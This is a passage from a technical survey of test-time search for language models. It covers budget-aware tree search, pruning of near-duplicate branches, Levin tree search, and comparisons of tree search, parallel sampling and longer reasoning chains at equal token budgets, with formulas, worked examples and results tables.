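(1/p) × (K + √(2K ln(1/ε)) + 2 ln(1/ε))

expansions. Suppose the value rises from 0.1 to 0.8 in seven steps, there are at most ten candidates, and values range from 0.1 to 1. For a 95% chance of reaching an answer, the formula requires about 1,950 expansions if the exponent never exceeds 1, and over 19 million if it can reach 5. A budget of five tool calls already brings the exponent to 5 before the last call. The guarantee therefore says nothing useful about the budgets in the experiments, and it covers reaching an answer, not reaching a right one.

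#### A similar rule for Monte Carlo tree search

Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, apply the same idea to Monte Carlo tree search. With ρ as the share of tokens left, an unfinished node that has no children yet scores

value + (1 − ρ) × depth / typical depth of an answer + ρ × exploration bonus

For a node with children, the program averages the first two terms over the node and its descendants. As ρ falls, the program becomes more likely to choose deep nodes and less likely to choose untried ones or add new branches to nodes it has already expanded.

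Suppose one node has a value of 0.8 at depth 2, another has 0.5 at depth 6, and answers typically appear at depth 8. Ignoring the exploration bonus, the program selects the shallow node at the start. With 10% of the budget left, the shallow node scores 1.03 and the deeper node scores 1.18, so the program works on the deeper one. This makes sense even though the deeper plan is less promising, because the program cannot return a plan that it has no tokens left to finish.

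### Spending less on near-duplicate branches

A search also wastes its budget when it expands several versions of the same idea. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a beam search on GSM8K with 20 children per node. They converted each continuation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Most pairs of continuations from the same node scored above 0.95. More similar continuations tended to reach fewer distinct answers.

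The researchers also found that similarity among a node's immediate next steps predicts similarity further down. A program can therefore set the budget for a subtree before generating it. It first calculates the spread of the siblings:

spread = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of siblings

The program then rescales the current nodes' spreads to a range of 0 to 1. If a node's rescaled spread is at least 0.5, each of its four children gets four children, which makes 16 new nodes. If the spread is lower, the program keeps only the two children with the highest values and gives each of them two children, which makes four.

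A proof shows that, in an idealised setting, fewer samples are enough to estimate how uncertain the final answer still is when the spread is low. The proof assumes that steps with similar embeddings leave a similar amount of uncertainty, but in mathematics, steps that look alike can lead to different answers, such as "x = 3" and "x = −3". The rescaling is another weakness, because whenever the spreads differ, the node with the lowest one falls below the threshold, even if all the nodes have varied children.

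The rule nevertheless saved tokens on MATH-500 with little change in accuracy:

| Search and evaluator | Accuracy before → after | Tokens per problem before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Monte Carlo, own confidence | 88.0% → 89.0% | 134,500 → 14,100 |
| Qwen3-32B, Monte Carlo, process reward model | 84.0% → 84.0% | 27,800 → 18,100 |
| Qwen3-32B, beam, own confidence | 86.7% → 85.0% | 10,100 → 7,500 |
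| Llama-3.1-8B, Monte Carlo, process reward model | 63.0% → 65.0% | 17,600 → 10,900 |
| GPT-4o, beam, process reward model | 68.0% → 67.0% | 38,000 → 22,800 |

The 90% saving in the first row is exceptional because the original search was unusually wasteful. A plain beam search with the same model and evaluator reached nearly the same accuracy with 10,100 tokens, fewer than the improved Monte Carlo search used. The savings in the other rows are about 25% to 40%.

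The method also saved time. The first search took about 50 minutes per problem before the change and under six minutes after it.

### Levin tree search: no evaluation calls

Another way to stretch a budget is to spend none of it on evaluation. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, guide the search with the probabilities that the language model computes anyway when it generates thoughts. They adapted Levin tree search, a method from 2018, which always expands the frontier node with the lowest

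cost = depth / probability of the path

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its thoughts. Suppose the model gives two first steps probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Their costs are 1.96 and 2.04, so the program expands the first. If that node's two children each have a probability of 0.5, each has a cost of 2 / 0.255, or about 7.8, so the program expands the other first step next. A depth-first search would explore the whole first branch before trying the second, unless it found an answer.

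The method comes with a limit on the number of expansions. If the cheapest finished solution in the tree has cost c, the program reaches a finished solution after at most about c expansions. The argument is short:

1. Every node the program expands before that solution costs no more than c, so its depth is at most c times its probability.
2. Each of these nodes lies on a path to one of the deepest expanded nodes, so their number is at most the sum of those nodes' depths.
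3. The deepest expanded nodes are on separate branches, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and their depths add up to at most c.

If the model gives each step of a four-step solution a probability of 0.5, the path has a probability of 1/16 and the limit is 64 expansions. With ten such steps, the limit is 10,240. Long thoughts make the limit much looser. If a path has four thoughts of 20 tokens each, and each token has a probability of 0.9, the path's probability is about 0.0002 and the limit is about 18,000. The guarantee is therefore most useful for short thoughts, such as moves in a puzzle.

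The limit applies to reaching any finished solution, right or wrong, and only among the thoughts the program has sampled. The program returns the first solution it reaches, so the method depends on the model giving higher probabilities to better steps. The confidence experiments described earlier show that models often fail to do this.

Pendurkar and Sharon compared Levin tree search with depth-first search on logic puzzles, sorting short lists and Blocksworld, a block-stacking planning task. They counted each evaluation call as one more thought and made the budget large enough for depth-first search to finish every problem. Levin tree search did at least as well as depth-first search in all 28 combinations of task and model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it solved 70.4% of the logic puzzles, compared with 49.0% for depth-first search, and 28.6% of the four-step Blocksworld problems, compared with 19.0%.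 The models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters. The results support Levin tree search as a way to search a tree, but the experiments did not include repeated sampling, so they don't show whether using a tree is better than sampling repeatedly.

### Trees and parallel samples at equal cost

Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search often improves on greedy decoding by 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming. But greedy decoding uses a small fraction of the computation, so a developer also needs to know how well parallel sampling would do with the same budget as the tree search.

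Miyamoto and colleagues gave several methods the same number of output tokens and the same 7-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved, averaged over three runs, on the hardest level of MATH-500 and on 60 AIME problems:

| Method | MATH, 10,000 tokens | MATH, 30,000 | AIME, 10,000 | AIME, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 22.4 | 22.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
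| Repeated revision | 24.9 | 24.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Best of repeated samples | 39.3 | 45.0 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 33.3 | 43.0 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| The same with the budget rule | 39.3 | 44.3 | 7.2 | 10.6 |

On MATH, repeated sampling beat ordinary tree search at both budgets, and adding the budget rule to tree search only closed the gap. With 20,000 tokens, the search with the budget rule was slightly ahead, at 46.5% against 43.8%. On the harder AIME problems, tree search did better, at 10.6% against 5.6%, but that is a difference of only about three problems out of 60. This fits the earlier expectation that search helps more when complete answers are rarely right.

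The budget in this experiment doesn't count the reward model's computation. Tree search needs a score for every step, whereas repeated sampling needs only one per answer, so a budget that included evaluation would favour repeated sampling more than this one does.

The other tree searches in the experiment did worse. The method from *Wider or Deeper?*, which chooses between new answers and refinements, averaged 32.6% on MATH across the three budgets, compared with 42.7% for repeated sampling. With Qwen2.5-7B and 30,000 tokens, it solved 65.9%, while repeated sampling solved 70.2%.

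The experiment by Cinquin and colleagues is stronger evidence for sampling, since best-of-8 matched a Monte Carlo search that used 11 times as many tokens. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* and similar work suggest that using the scores better can change such results, and a more recent comparison supports this. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) tested the small model Phi-3.5-mini on MATH-500 with a search budget of 64. Best-of-N reached 65.8% and a search guided by step scores reached 66.4%, practically the same. Adding a penalty against over-optimisation raised the search's score to 70.2% with almost no extra running time.

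Tree search has a clearer advantage where early steps decide the outcome, as in the Game of 24 experiments described earlier.

The evidence for agents is also mixed. BAVT beat parallel attempts at every budget tested, and the coding search guided by a bug-reproducing test beat eight samples. But in Graviet and Shah's snapshot experiment, fresh attempts did better than continuing from saved states. The two successful searches had informative feedback after each step, from retrieved documents or running code, whereas the snapshot program ranked states by signs of activity.

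### Longer reasoning at equal cost

A developer can also use the budget for a longer chain of thought, but simply asking the model for more reasoning is a poor way to use it. In the table above, repeatedly telling Llama-3.1-8B to think again hardly improved on one greedy answer, even with 30,000 tokens.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models, although they have learned to check their own work, get better results from independent solutions than from a series in which they see their earlier solutions. The researchers consider three explanations: the vote or selection at the end helps, the longer context hurts, and seeing earlier answers makes the model explore less. A tree partly avoids the last two problems because each branch contains only its own history.

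Whether a longer chain is better also depends on the model and the problem. Agarwal and colleagues generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. For each model, they divided the chains into short and long ones and compared the two on problems that had both. The table shows the percentage of correct chains for three reasoning models:

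| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 72 | 61 | 48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 85 | 48 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 63 | 22 | 45 |

On easy problems, short chains were more often right with all three models. On hard problems, long chains were right more often with Qwen3-32B and slightly more often with GPT-OSS-120B, but less often with DeepSeek-R1. The researchers did not set the lengths, and a chain may be long because the model has already gone wrong, so these figures do not show that cutting a chain short would improve it. They do suggest a simple rule for models like DeepSeek-R1, which is to start several chains at once, stop when the first few finish, and take a vote among those. This saves tokens and waiting time.

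In the same study, wider beams never helped in beam search. With DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam held more than two partial answers. The beam search ranked partial answers by the model's own probabilities, so this is evidence against using a search budget to find more probable text, but not against search with a good value model.

The value-guided search by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, is a better test of tree search for reasoning models. At the same budget, it beat a weighted vote over parallel samples by a small margin.

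Comparing a tree directly with a single long chain is harder at small budgets, because one chain can use most of the tokens. Miyamoto and colleagues switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode for this reason. In the BAVT experiments, GPT-OSS-20B ran with its reasoning mode on but was limited to 512 tokens per call. At the smallest budget, its parallel attempts scored lower than those of Qwen3-30B, which writes no long chain. A limit of a few thousand tokens can therefore understate a reasoning model's ability by cutting off its reasoning.
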